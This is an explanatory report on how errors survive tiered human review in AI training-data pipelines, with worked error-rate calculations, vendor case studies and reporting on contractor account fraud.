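# How errors pass through tiered review in human feedback pipelines

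## Who checks whom in a human feedback pipeline

Human feedback, in AI training, means the examples and judgements that people produce for a model to learn from. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model a broad command of language, but it also tends to reproduce whatever is in its data, including harmful or biased passages. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback, much of which they buy from vendors. The vendors hire contractors to produce the feedback and check the work largely by paying other contractors to review it.

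Tiered review arranges checking in levels. A writer produces the first version of an item, which may be a prompt, an answer, a rating, a critique or a set of grading criteria. A reviewer approves the item, corrects it or returns it. An auditor then checks a sample of the items that reviewers have passed, mainly to measure quality and secondarily to fix errors. A second person may catch what the first one missed. How often that happens depends on what the second person can see and has time for, and on whether both people share the same misunderstanding.

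### What the contractors make

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour. A demonstration is usually a prompt with an answer that a person has written.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using preferences, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, annotators rank several of the model's outputs. If more than one person has ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, leave out the reward model and train on the preferences directly.

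A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring answers to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well. A computer can score program code by testing whether it runs, but few other kinds of work have such a test. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on having professionals write down what makes a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy good, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a feature from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on contractors at the data vendor Mercor.

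Errors spread differently in the three kinds of feedback. A wrong demonstration is one bad example among many. A wrong line in a rubric applies to every answer the model tries for that prompt. If preferences have a consistent slant, the reward model learns it and applies it when scoring outputs no person has seen.

### One item on its way to the customer

Suppose a contractor has to write a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric. The prompt asks for the simple interest on a loan of $12,000 at 6 per cent a year over 18 months. The contractor converts 18 months to 1.8 years instead of 1.5, and so gets $1,296 instead of $1,080. The contractor then drafts the rubric from this answer, so the first criterion gives credit for stating $1,296.

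The writer sees the task and the project's guideline, which describes what a good item looks like. The writer can change anything before submitting an item, but afterwards can change only what a reviewer sends back. Vendors commonly score writers on how many of their items reviewers accept and how long they take on each one. Many vendors also mix gold items into ordinary work, which are tasks whose correct answer the vendor already knows.

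The reviewer sees the finished item and the same guideline, and may pass the item, edit it or return it with a comment. In this case the answer and the rubric agree, so a reviewer who only compares them will pass both, and will find the mistake only by redoing the calculation. Reviewers' scores usually depend on how many items they review and how often an auditor disagrees with them.

The auditor might sample one in twenty of the passed items and work through each from scratch. An auditor who finds the incorrect $1,296 will no doubt have it fixed, but the discovery matters more as evidence about the reviewer and the unaudited items. If the vendor scores auditors at all, it has to compare their verdicts with one another's or with the customer's.

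The customer, the company that trains the model, receives a batch of items and some summary figures on quality. It can run its own checks, reject the batch or change the guideline. It is often far removed from the writer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers between contractors and companies such as OpenAI and Meta. A Mercor contractor whom 凤凰网 calls Katya spent hours on each set of prompt, ideal answer and criteria, which then went to other workers for more review. Her managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for.

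A handful of terms make it possible to put numbers on this path:

- Coverage is the share of items that a tier actually checks.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong items that a tier puts right when it checks them.
- The false-correction rate is the share of correct items that a tier makes wrong when it checks them, as when a reviewer changes a sound $1,080 to $1,296.
- Residual error is the share of items still wrong after a given tier.
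- A seeded error is a known mistake that the vendor places in an item to test whether a reviewer finds it.
- A shared error is a mistake that several tiers are likely to make or miss together because it has one cause. If the guideline itself told everyone to convert months into years by dividing by ten, any number of reviewers could follow it faithfully and pass the $1,296.

Information also has to pass back down the tiers. Writers can learn from a returned item if it comes with a reason, and the vendor can learn from a pattern of returned items that the guideline needs another paragraph. In practice this feedback is often poor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Only 14 per cent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.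 One worker, who had been on several platforms, described unexplained rejections and asked how anyone could improve from them. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the respondents were people who chose to answer a union's survey, and the results may be worse than they would be for the trade as a whole.

### Three pipelines

Google gets much of its rating work through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that sells an "Expert Rater Service" (GlobalLogic's *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions*). According to a February 2025 union complaint, the group numbered around 1,800 employees who rate, label and train for Google's AI products (Eidelson 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Ricardo Levario, the man at the centre of that complaint, was a task lead on a team of "super-raters". Their title need not mean that they review anyone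 else's work. Besides the direct employees, others work for at least seven subcontractors, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

Reviewers with more authority do not always have more expertise. Allison Harbin, who holds a doctorate and worked on Google's Gemini model through GlobalLogic, complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* that the people with the final say on the model's ethics were not ethicists. The same people settled contractors' disagreements over how to word answers to sensitive questions. This is one former worker's view, and GlobalLogic did not respond to the newspaper's request for an interview. Until late 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Android Authority reports that new rules then told them not to skip such prompts and to "rate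 the parts of the prompt you understand". Anyone reviewing those ratings therefore has a greater need for the expertise the raters lack.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each one, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. This first-tier work already looks like review because the contractor is judging a machine's answer, but the rating is a new item that can itself be wrong, so this report calls the contractor the writer. The summary is useful because it would let a reviewer tell a contractor who misread the request from one who understood it but judged the replies badly.

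At Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, contractors check other contractors. The 凤凰网 feature draws on interviews with more than thirty workers along this supply chain. Some wrote rubrics, some graded those rubrics, and others used rubrics to judge a chatbot's answers or to write the ideal answer. Because the projects run under code names, a contractor usually cannot tell which company's model a layer of review is for. In one type of project, a team invents a hundred or more files for a fictional business, and a second team uses them to devise requests that the model cannot fulfil. A mistake in the files then reaches the second team as a fact about the business, and it may look like a failure of the model.

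The third pipeline is the best documented. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the data company Centific had people mark personal data (names, passport numbers, bank accounts) in more than 40,000 texts from 13 language regions. Candidates had to score at least 85 per cent on an entry test. At least two annotators then labelled each text independently, and software compared their labels. A text was accepted if agreement reached the region's threshold, which was 85 per cent or higher. Otherwise an expert reviewer on the quality-assurance team chose the better submission, adjusted it where necessary and declared it the "ground truth". Quality managers oversaw that team.

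Reviewers at Centific also recorded whether each error was a missing label, a wrong label, or a label that began or ended in the wrong place. These records counted toward each annotator's quality score, and managers used them to decide whom to retrain, whom to remove and who should get more tasks. Annotators received extra training on common errors and could ask questions in live sessions. This is about as complete a system for giving annotators feedback as any vendor has publicly described.

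Reviewers looked at every flagged case in the small pilot, at 50 to 80 per cent of disagreements in the training phase, and at only 10 to 15 per cent of the data in production, where cost and volume ruled out more. For most items, agreement between two annotators took the place of a reviewer. That check misses errors that both annotators make, such as misunderstanding a national identity number in the same way. The project's accuracy figures cannot reveal reviewers' errors, because they measure only how closely the annotators matched the reviewer's labels.

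Small expert projects can review work much more thoroughly. *FINCH* (2025) is a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting workflows for testing AI agents rather than a source of training feedback, but its five experts used the same division of labour. One of them reviewed full time and wrote nothing. Typically two people other than the author reviewed each workflow. About 40 per cent of the workflows were revised at least once, and more than twenty needed three rounds or more. Some revisions aligned the team's standards rather than fixing mistakes, but the revision rate suggests that a careful second reader often finds something to change even in specialists' work. The work took over 700 hours, or about four hours per workflow. By contrast, one fact-checker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had five minutes per task.

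### Four reasons why an item is wrong

Some of Centific's annotators marked a text as containing no personal data when it plainly did. The label alone does not show why, and there are at least four possible reasons.

An error may be an honest mistake, as when an annotator who knows the rule and has read the text overlooks a number in the middle of a long paragraph. Tiered review works best on mistakes of this sort, because a second reader has no special reason to miss the same detail.

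The mistake may also have come from an unclear guideline. The annotator saw the number but thought it fell outside the list, which is easy to do when tax and identity numbers differ from country to country. A reviewer who relies on the same document may well make the same mistake, so the error is shared. Workers think unclear guidelines cause a large share of errors. A GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that management expected 97 per cent accuracy on the basis of documents that did not cover the range of answers raters saw each day. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of all poor or unusable work. The fact-checker has an interest in blaming the instructions, but workers do see confusion that a reviewer using the same document may miss.

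A third explanation is that the annotator put in little effort and did not read to the end. Tiredness and tight time limits cause this as readily as indifference does, and reviewers are just as prone to it. A reviewer who skims leaves the same record as one who reads every line and finds nothing wrong.

Finally, the annotator may be engaged in contractor reward hacking, which means raising one's pay or score under the pipeline's rules without doing the work that the score should measure. "Nothing found" is the quickest answer to give, and a contractor who knows that reviewers open few items can give it without looking and hope not to be caught. Unlike someone who just puts in little effort, this contractor studies the checks and adapts to them, so a check that worked last month may stop working. The best-known current form is having a chatbot do the task, and OpenAI contractors have lost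 their jobs over it, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

A vendor that records all four as "wrong" will tend to apply the same remedy to all of them, usually retraining or removing the contractor. Retraining doesn't stop a contractor who knows the rule and is evading it, and removing people leaves an ambiguous guideline in place for their replacements.

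### When a correction is only a second opinion

The reviewer who changes $1,296 to $1,080 has removed an error. It is much less clear whether a reviewer has corrected anything by changing a rating from "harmful" to "harmless", or by preferring the warmer of two answers where the writer preferred the brisker one. Coyne argues that this depends on which of three possible roles the annotators have.

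Under the first model, extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who disagree with a label therefore have, in Coyne's words, "no reason at all not to overrule their annotators". OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 came close to this model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Tiered review fits this model easily, because a reviewer's correction is an improvement if the reviewer predicts the designers' verdict better than the writer does.

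In the second case, evidence, annotators supply information that the designers lack. If the information concerns a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, a reviewer should overrule a writer only if the reviewer knows more about the subject. A former contractor on the Outlier platform, an expert in business, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a non-expert had marked down a response in that field. If the information concerns what a community finds offensive, an unusual rating may accurately report a minority's view, and a reviewer who changes it to match the majority destroys the data the project set out to collect. Coyne therefore advises against using gold labels and agreement scores for this kind of data.

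The third role is authority. A representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system should behave, much as a jury has a right to its verdict. A reviewer who answers to the developer and overrules the group takes that right away. The group's discretion has limits, since Coyne requires that a judgement about harm be a reasonable view of harm. An annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button has made a mistake in any of the three roles.

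Guidelines seldom tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and an annotator could judge that by company policy, public opinion or personal conviction. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If so, a reviewer who imposes one reading raises measured agreement without settling whose reading should apply. The Outlier contractor made a similar point, saying that the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective".

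Coyne's remedy is to split annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to its purpose. In a tiered pipeline, a reviewer could then overwrite a wrong sum or a broken format, but would record a different view of tone or offensiveness alongside the writer's. The split also affects how review is measured. A catch rate counts the errors a reviewer fixes, and a false-correction rate counts the correct items a reviewer makes wrong, so both need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on which of the two people looked last.

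## Calculating how many errors survive each tier

For items with a right answer, such as the interest on a loan, we can estimate how many errors get past a tier from its coverage, catch rate and false-correction rate. The estimate's weak point is the assumption that a second reviewer is as likely to spot the remaining errors as the first was to spot the original ones.

### From one tier to several

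Let e₀ be the share of items that are wrong when writers submit them. A tier with coverage r and catch rate c, which picks the items it checks at random, leaves 1 − rc of the original errors in place. Correct items are 1 − e₀ of the total, so a false-correction rate of f adds (1 − e₀)rf. The residual error after one tier is

e₁ = e₀(1 − rc) + (1 − e₀)rf

Suppose writers get 20 per cent of items wrong. Reviewers check every item, fix 60 per cent of the errors and spoil 3 per cent of the correct items. Out of 1,000 items, 200 arrive wrong. The reviewers fix 120 of those and miss 80. They also spoil 24 of the 800 correct items, so 104 items, or 10.4 per cent, leave the tier wrong. A second tier with the same rates fixes about 62 of those 104 and spoils about 27 others, which leaves 6.8 per cent of items wrong. A third tier lowers that to 5.5 per cent. Each tier takes the same number of reviewing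 hours, but the first lowers the error rate by 9.6 percentage points, the second by 3.6 and the third by only 1.3.

Repairs dwindle as errors become rare, while the stock of correct items that a reviewer might spoil keeps growing. The two cancel out when ec = (1 − e)f, which happens at

e = f / (c + f)

In this example, the floor is 0.03/0.63, or 4.8 per cent. Each further tier of the same kind closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap between the error rate and this floor, so adding more tiers cannot bring the rate below it.

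The floor does not depend on coverage, because a reviewer who opens fewer items corrects and introduces proportionally fewer errors, but coverage does determine how quickly the residual error falls. At 15 per cent coverage, the most that Centific's experts managed in production, one tier in this example would reduce the error only from 20 per cent to 18.6 per cent. Centific chose many of the items to review by looking for disagreement between annotators, so it presumably did better than it would have with a random 15 per cent.

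The false-correction rate affects the floor more than its size suggests. Raising the catch rate from 60 to 90 per cent lowers the floor from 4.8 to 3.2 per cent. Keeping the catch rate at 60 per cent and cutting false corrections from 3 to 1 per cent lowers it to 1.6 per cent. A vendor that counts only the errors its reviewers find does not measure false corrections, which limit its accuracy most.

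### When review makes a batch worse

Review does harm when it spoils more items than it repairs, that is, when (1 − e₀)f is greater than e₀c. This happens exactly when e₀ is below the floor. If the reviewers from the example check 1,000 items from good writers, who get only 3 per cent wrong, they repair 18 of the 30 wrong items but spoil 29 of the 970 correct ones, so errors rise from 30 to 41.

Hasty reviewers can add errors to the work of fairly ordinary writers. Someone who skims might catch 30 per cent of errors and wrongly change 5 per cent of correct items. The floor for such a reviewer is 14.3 per cent, so writers who get 10 per cent wrong would send in 100 errors per 1,000 items and get back 115. One way this can happen is that the writer knows the subject better than the reviewer, and so leaves few errors to fix and many correct answers that the reviewer could change. The Outlier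 contractor described such a case, in which a non-expert marked down the contractor's answer to a business question.

Factory inspectors mostly reject units instead of fixing them, but they make the same two kinds of mistake. In *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) call a defective unit that an inspector passes "false conforming" and a good unit that an inspector rejects "false defective". They model several inspectors who judge the same units without seeing one another's verdicts. If every inspector has to approve a unit, the plan rejects too many good units unless inspection errors are very rare, because each extra inspector might wrongly reject one. A majority rule still works when inspectors err fairly often.

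A majority rule would also let a feedback pipeline get below the floor. Suppose three reviewers judge each item separately, and the vendor changes it only if at least two agree on the correction. If each reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and spoils 3 per cent of correct items, as before, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 65 per cent of errors and spoil only 0.26 per cent of correct items. For the good writers, this lowers the error rate from 3 per cent to 1.3, whereas three reviewers working in sequence would raise it to 4.7. For the writers who start at 20 per cent, working in sequence is better, leaving 5.5 per cent compared with 7.3 under the majority rule. The case for requiring agreement is therefore stronger when the writers are more reliable.

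### Errors that are hard for everyone

All of these figures are calculated as if every error were equally easy to catch. Engineers make the same assumption when they reason that two inspections, each finding 90 per cent of defects, will together find 99 per cent, because the chance of missing a defect twice is 0.1 × 0.1. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* points out that this multiplication is valid only if the inspections are independent, which two inspections of the same thing seldom are. But it goes too far in concluding that repeated inspections "won't improve the probability of detecting what you are looking for". A second inspection often finds defects that the first missed, though fewer than the multiplication predicts.

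Independence between errors requires fairly strict conditions. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, estimate crowd workers' error rates from how often the workers disagree. Their method assumes that one worker's mistake on a task has no bearing on another's, which they say is true as long as workers don't collude and tasks are equally difficult. They admit that real tasks vary in difficulty and expect this to create "a small amount of correlation", though the correlation may not be small.

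This example uses the same 20 per cent error rate but sets false corrections to zero to simplify the comparison. Half of the errors are easy, like a misspelt name, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them. The other half are hard, like a plausible figure that only a recalculation would expose, and a reviewer catches 30 per cent. The average catch rate is still 60 per cent, so the first tier performs exactly as before and leaves 8 per cent of items wrong. Easy errors now account for only one of those 8 percentage points, and hard errors account for the other seven. A second reviewer with the same catch rates for each type therefore catches only 37.5 per cent of the remaining errors.

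| Tiers | Residual error if all errors are equally hard | Residual error if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| One | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Two | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Three | 1.3% | 3.4% |

A vendor that uses the first tier's measured catch rate to predict the second tier's will be too optimistic, even if the reviewers never speak to each other and are equally careful.

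Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this holds in general. They assign each possible fault a difficulty, meaning the chance that one application of a checking procedure misses it. Two applications miss that fault with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaged over all faults, the square of a varying quantity is larger than the square of its average, and the excess is exactly the variance of the difficulty:

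chance that both miss = (average chance of a miss)² + variance of difficulty

The naive calculation is correct only if every fault is equally hard to find. In the example above, the average chance of a miss is 0.4 and the variance is 0.09. Adding the variance to the square of the average, 0.16, gives 0.25, so a quarter of the original 20 per cent survives, which is the 5 per cent in the table.

An experiment on railway signalling software illustrates the theorem. The experimenters trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and gave them two simulated programs, each with eight seeded faults. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were much harder to find than others. Every checker found one of them, while 81 per cent missed another. On average, a checker missed 42.6 per cent of the faults. If misses were independent,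 two checkers would both miss 18.1 per cent, but calculating the chance for each fault separately and then averaging gives 24.4 per cent.

Littlewood and colleagues calculated the double miss rate from how many students missed each fault. No student actually reviewed a program after another, so none could copy a colleague or relax because someone else had already looked. The gap therefore comes only from differences in how hard the faults were to find, and a real sequence of reviewers could do worse.

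The same data suggest that pairing different review methods leaves fewer errors. Testers missed more faults than checkers, 48.3 per cent on average, but they missed different ones. In the second program, 94 per cent of testers missed a fault that only 15 per cent of checkers missed. One checker and one tester together would leave 18.9 per cent of faults, which is fewer than two checkers would leave and slightly fewer than the 20.6 per cent expected if the pair's misses were independent. In a feedback pipeline, the equivalent would be for one reviewer to redo the calculation without looking at the rubric and another to compare the rubric with the prompt. Each might be a mediocre reviewer alone. The advantage of mixing methods was large in the second program but modest in the first, where testers and checkers tended slightly to miss the same faults.

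A second check sometimes catches nearly as many errors as it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), 280 people on an online platform sorted 2,000 abstracts into relevant and irrelevant for two medical literature reviews whose results were already known. One screener missed 13.4 per cent of the relevant studies and two missed 2.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, two would miss 1.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error. This may be because screeners mostly missed abstracts through lapses of attention, which happen to different people at different times.

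Adding a second screener raised the share of irrelevant abstracts wrongly kept from 20.8 to 31.3 per cent, as one would expect if a single vote was enough to keep an abstract. In literature screening, a wrongly kept abstract only means more reading later, but a reviewer in a feedback pipeline who wrongly objects to an item may change it on the spot and introduce an error into the product.

### What happens when reviewers know about each other

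In practice, the second reviewer usually knows that someone has already checked the work, and the first may know that someone will check it again. Knowing this can change how hard each reviewer looks, so the catch rate itself can depend on the number of tiers.

Part of the change comes from errors becoming rarer. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a modelling study of factory quality control, describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each successive stage of reinspection. It models an inspector who weighs uncertain evidence and is cautious about calling an item defective. Such an inspector has good reason to want stronger evidence when almost every item is sound. The study still concluded that two inspectors are better than one, and that better inspectors give better results. The method of combining the two verdicts made a difference of only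 5 to 10 per cent.

A more cautious reviewer also introduces fewer errors into correct items, so the effect on the running example is small. If the second reviewer's catch rate fell from 60 to 40 per cent and false corrections fell from 3 to 1 per cent, the second tier would leave 7.1 per cent of items wrong instead of 6.8.

Loss of effort does more damage. Psychologists call it social loafing when people work less hard in a group than they would alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which participants monitored an automated system. Those who shared the job with someone else and expected no feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even a team's combined results were no better than one person's. When participants sharing the job expected individual feedback, they each performed about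 as well as people working alone, and two people together did better than one.

In the running example, losing a quarter of the catch rate would lower it from 60 per cent to 45. If both reviewers' catch rates fell that much and they still spoiled 3 per cent of correct items, two tiers would leave 10.0 per cent of items wrong. A single reviewer who knew nobody else was checking would leave 10.4 per cent wrong. The second tier would therefore double the vendor's review bill and lower the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

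The partner can also be a machine. In an experiment reported by Gizmodo, people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects when the researchers told them that a competent robot had already checked the board. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues more generally, on theoretical grounds, that adding redundant people can make a system less reliable because each can free-ride on the others. A reviewer has less reason to read carefully when the effort is all theirs and they expect somebody else to catch the errors they miss.

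People don't always slacken when they have a back-up, though. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that in a routine error-checking task, a back-up could either strengthen or blur people's sense of accountability, depending on the back-up's status. Accountability could make people more accurate and keep them on the task longer. The same two-tier structure may therefore perform quite differently in two companies, depending on whether anyone can tell who missed an error.

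Hospitals have used second checks for decades, typically by having another nurse confirm a drug and its dose before a patient receives it. There is little evidence that this helps. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Double-checking was therefore associated with about 29 per cent fewer errors. The tier formula would give the same reduction for a catch rate of 29 per cent, with full coverage and no false corrections. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

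A likely reason is that the second nurse rarely checks independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study in which observers found that nurses performed more than 90 per cent of the double-checks, but that only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced what the second looked for. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. There were too few independent checks to establish how much they would have helped.

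Much like the second nurse, a reviewer in a feedback pipeline sees someone else's answer from the start. A reviewer who reads that 18 months is 1.8 years, followed by a calculation, may check the multiplication and never question the 1.8. The obvious countermeasure is blind review, which hides the writer's answer until the reviewer has worked out their own, but it takes more time per item.

### Errors that no tier can see

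Reviewers who follow a faulty guideline catch none of the errors it causes. Suppose that 3 of the 20 percentage points of error come from a faulty rule that every tier follows, and that reviewers at each tier catch 60 per cent of the other errors and introduce no new ones. One tier leaves 9.8 per cent wrong, two leave 5.7 per cent and three leave 4.1 per cent. Further tiers bring the error rate closer to 3 per cent but never below it, however careful the reviewers are.

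When a guideline is wrong, review can add errors as well as fail to remove them. Some writers will ignore a bad rule because they know better, and reviewers who enforce it will then make their correct answers wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items involve converting months into years, and the guideline is to divide by ten. Writers follow the guideline on 30 of them and get the wrong answer. On the other 20 they correctly divide by twelve. Reviewers who enforce the guideline with a catch rate of 60 per cent change 12 of those 20 correct answers, which brings the number of wrong answers to 42. A second tier with the same catch rate raises it to about 47.

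An auditor who marks against the same guideline would record steady improvement. Departures from the rule fall from 20 to 8 and then to about 3, while the true number of errors rises from 30 to 47. Better reviewers would only speed up both trends. To discover the problem, the vendor needs someone who judges the answers independently of the guideline, such as a customer who uses them or a specialist who hasn't been trained on the house rules.

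Agreement between tiers is poor evidence that such a problem is absent. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated review by people and AI agents and identified a case where it was impossible to tell from the public records why two reviewers agreed. They might share the same source of error, or one might have copied the other. Blind review prevents copying but does not correct a shared misconception. Wang argues that anyone who relies on several reviewers must measure how correlated their errors are or state what they are assuming about that correlation. Different names on the reviews do not establish independence, and two people who consult the same AI model may be less independent than they look.

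### One mistaken reviewer and twenty writers

The tier formula describes items moving up through the pipeline, but it leaves out how reviewers' comments change what writers submit next. This effect can be the most valuable part of review. If good comments lowered the writers' error rate from 20 per cent to 15, the original single tier would leave about 8.6 per cent of items wrong instead of 10.4, with no additional reviewing.

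Some evidence suggests that crowd workers learn from each other's work. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites earlier studies in which people who reviewed others' work later performed better on similar tasks. In its own experiments on image labelling, reading text from images and audio transcription, workers who could communicate with a peer did significantly better than those who worked alone. These results concern improvement, but presumably a worker who takes advice on trust will learn a false rule as readily as a true one, and a reviewer's comments carry more authority than a peer's.

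Suppose the guideline is now correct, but one reviewer is convinced that dividing months by ten gives years. The reviewer handles 20 writers, who each submit 50 items a week. Five of each writer's items need the conversion, which makes 100 out of 1,000 a week. All the writers start out converting correctly. The reviewer checks a random 30 per cent of the items, replaces every correct conversion in them with a wrong one, and sends the writer a comment.

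In the first week, this spoils 30 items. About 17 of the 20 writers have at least one of their five conversions changed and receive a comment. Suppose about half of them, eight writers, adopt the reviewer's rule. In the second week those eight get all 40 of their conversions wrong, including the ones the reviewer never opens. The reviewer also spoils 18 of the conversions by the other 12 writers, which brings the total to 58. If five more writers adopt the rule after the second week's comments, the third week brings about 76 wrong items. The weekly total approaches 100, although the reviewer still opens only 30 per cent of the work. A single writer who held the same false belief but influenced nobody would have produced five wrong items a week.

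As writers adopt a reviewer's mistaken rule, the reviewer returns fewer items and the acceptance rate rises, which a manager could mistake for successful training. Even a vendor that bases extra training on common errors, as Centific did, would record the reviewer's misconception as the annotators' mistake.

The error spreads further if the vendor promotes the writers with the highest acceptance rates. A writer who still divides by twelve has about three in every 100 items returned for it, while one who has adopted the reviewer's rule has none. If the writers are otherwise alike, the vendor will first promote those who use the reviewer's rule. If it promotes two of them and gives each 20 new writers, three reviewers will be teaching the false rule to 60 people, who handle 300 relevant items a week.

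Promoting reviewers by volume doesn't favour the converts, but it does nothing to keep them out. FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, long relied on volunteers to transcribe historical records. According to LDS365, a website for Latter-day Saints, volunteers would gain the right to review other people's batches after indexing 1,000 records. Himes (2021), a volunteer writing on the organisation's forum, objected that nobody could know whether such reviewers understood even the important questions in the instructions. Himes wrote that an earlier system had required 30,000 records or more and, supposedly, some training. This is one experienced volunteer's complaint, and Himes did not measure errors, but a count of finished records cannot distinguish someone who has learned the rules from someone who has repeated the same mistake 1,000 times.

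FamilySearch did not let reviewers contact indexers directly, and Himes thought allowing it "could be a disaster". A reviewer could send a batch back and use a form to tell FamilySearch that the indexer might need help. This restriction keeps a reviewer's misconception from spreading to indexers through comments, but it also stops a good reviewer from explaining a rule to the person who broke it.

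An auditor who knows the right rule has a fair chance of stopping the spread early. With 30 spoiled items among the first week's 1,000, an audit of 50 random items would include at least one of them nearly four times in five. The auditor would also have to trace the mistake to the reviewer. The item still carries the writer's name, so if the auditor records only "wrong conversion", the writer would be retrained instead of the reviewer. An auditor who trained on the same reviewer's team may have learned the same wrong rule and miss the mistake entirely.

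## Admitting writers and keeping review capacity ahead of volume

The tier formula takes as given how often writers get items wrong and what share of items a tier checks. A vendor largely settles both when it decides whom to admit and how quickly. A careful vendor checks each applicant's identity and credentials, sets a qualification test, pays for some training, and reviews everything the new writer submits during a trial period. People can evade every step, and the trial uses reviewing hours that the vendor also needs for its existing writers.

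### Knowing who is doing the work

An identity check ties a degree, a test score or a ban to one person, but it doesn't measure that person's work. It prevents an unqualified applicant from using somebody else's record and a contractor who lost an account for cheating from opening another.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people join Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors. Applicants enter their name, address and phone number, confirm the number, and provide identification and tax details. Their verified account is then "ready to task". Mercor asks for more, and 凤凰网 reports that Katya, the contractor mentioned earlier, had an on-camera interview with an AI system and then had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software.

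Such checks fail when a real person lends their identity to someone else. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members and met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. Felix began opening an Outlier account with a Spanish phone number. He appeared to be in Spain by using a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet connection. Platforms easily spot a commercial virtual private network (VPN) because its addresses are well known, but a home connection looks like any other contractor's. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for photo identification, which an accomplice would have uploaded.

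Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The number of adverts overstates the number of working accounts for sale, because some sellers are swindlers. One took $100 from the reporters and then demanded another $50 without handing over an account.

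When an account is rented out, its record no longer describes the person using it. An owner with a doctorate can pass the entry test and then hand the account to someone who could not. People who rent accounts may still do the work well. One Kenyan told AlgorithmWatch about doing mathematics, chemistry and biology tasks on a Canadian's account for half the earnings, and said that poor work got accounts suspended.

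For some tasks the worker's location matters too. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, followed 1,834 supposedly US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Over six months, 68 per cent of them connected at least once through a remote desktop, which lets a person operate a computer somewhere else. This is a common way to lie about location, though it does not prove that these workers did so. The connection also ruined their ratings because it compresses the video again, and remote users failed to notice severe freezes in the picture. On Prolific, another marketplace, only 3 per cent of 3,180 participants used remote desktops.

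A live interview is harder to fake than a form, but applicants can hire someone to attend it for them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found an advert offering $60 an hour for a native English speaker to "represent [a] profile in all interview stages" and in daily contact with the team. A related advert from the same source drew 72 applications. According to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks.

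Checks on applicants also do little good if the vendor's own staff bypass them. Forbes reports that the Mercor manager who ran the Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former employee says that one project required doctoral-level computer science and that the manager had his father do most of the work. Mercor fired the manager, and its spokesperson told Forbes that the company recovered the money and that customers lost none, which leaves open whether the work was good.

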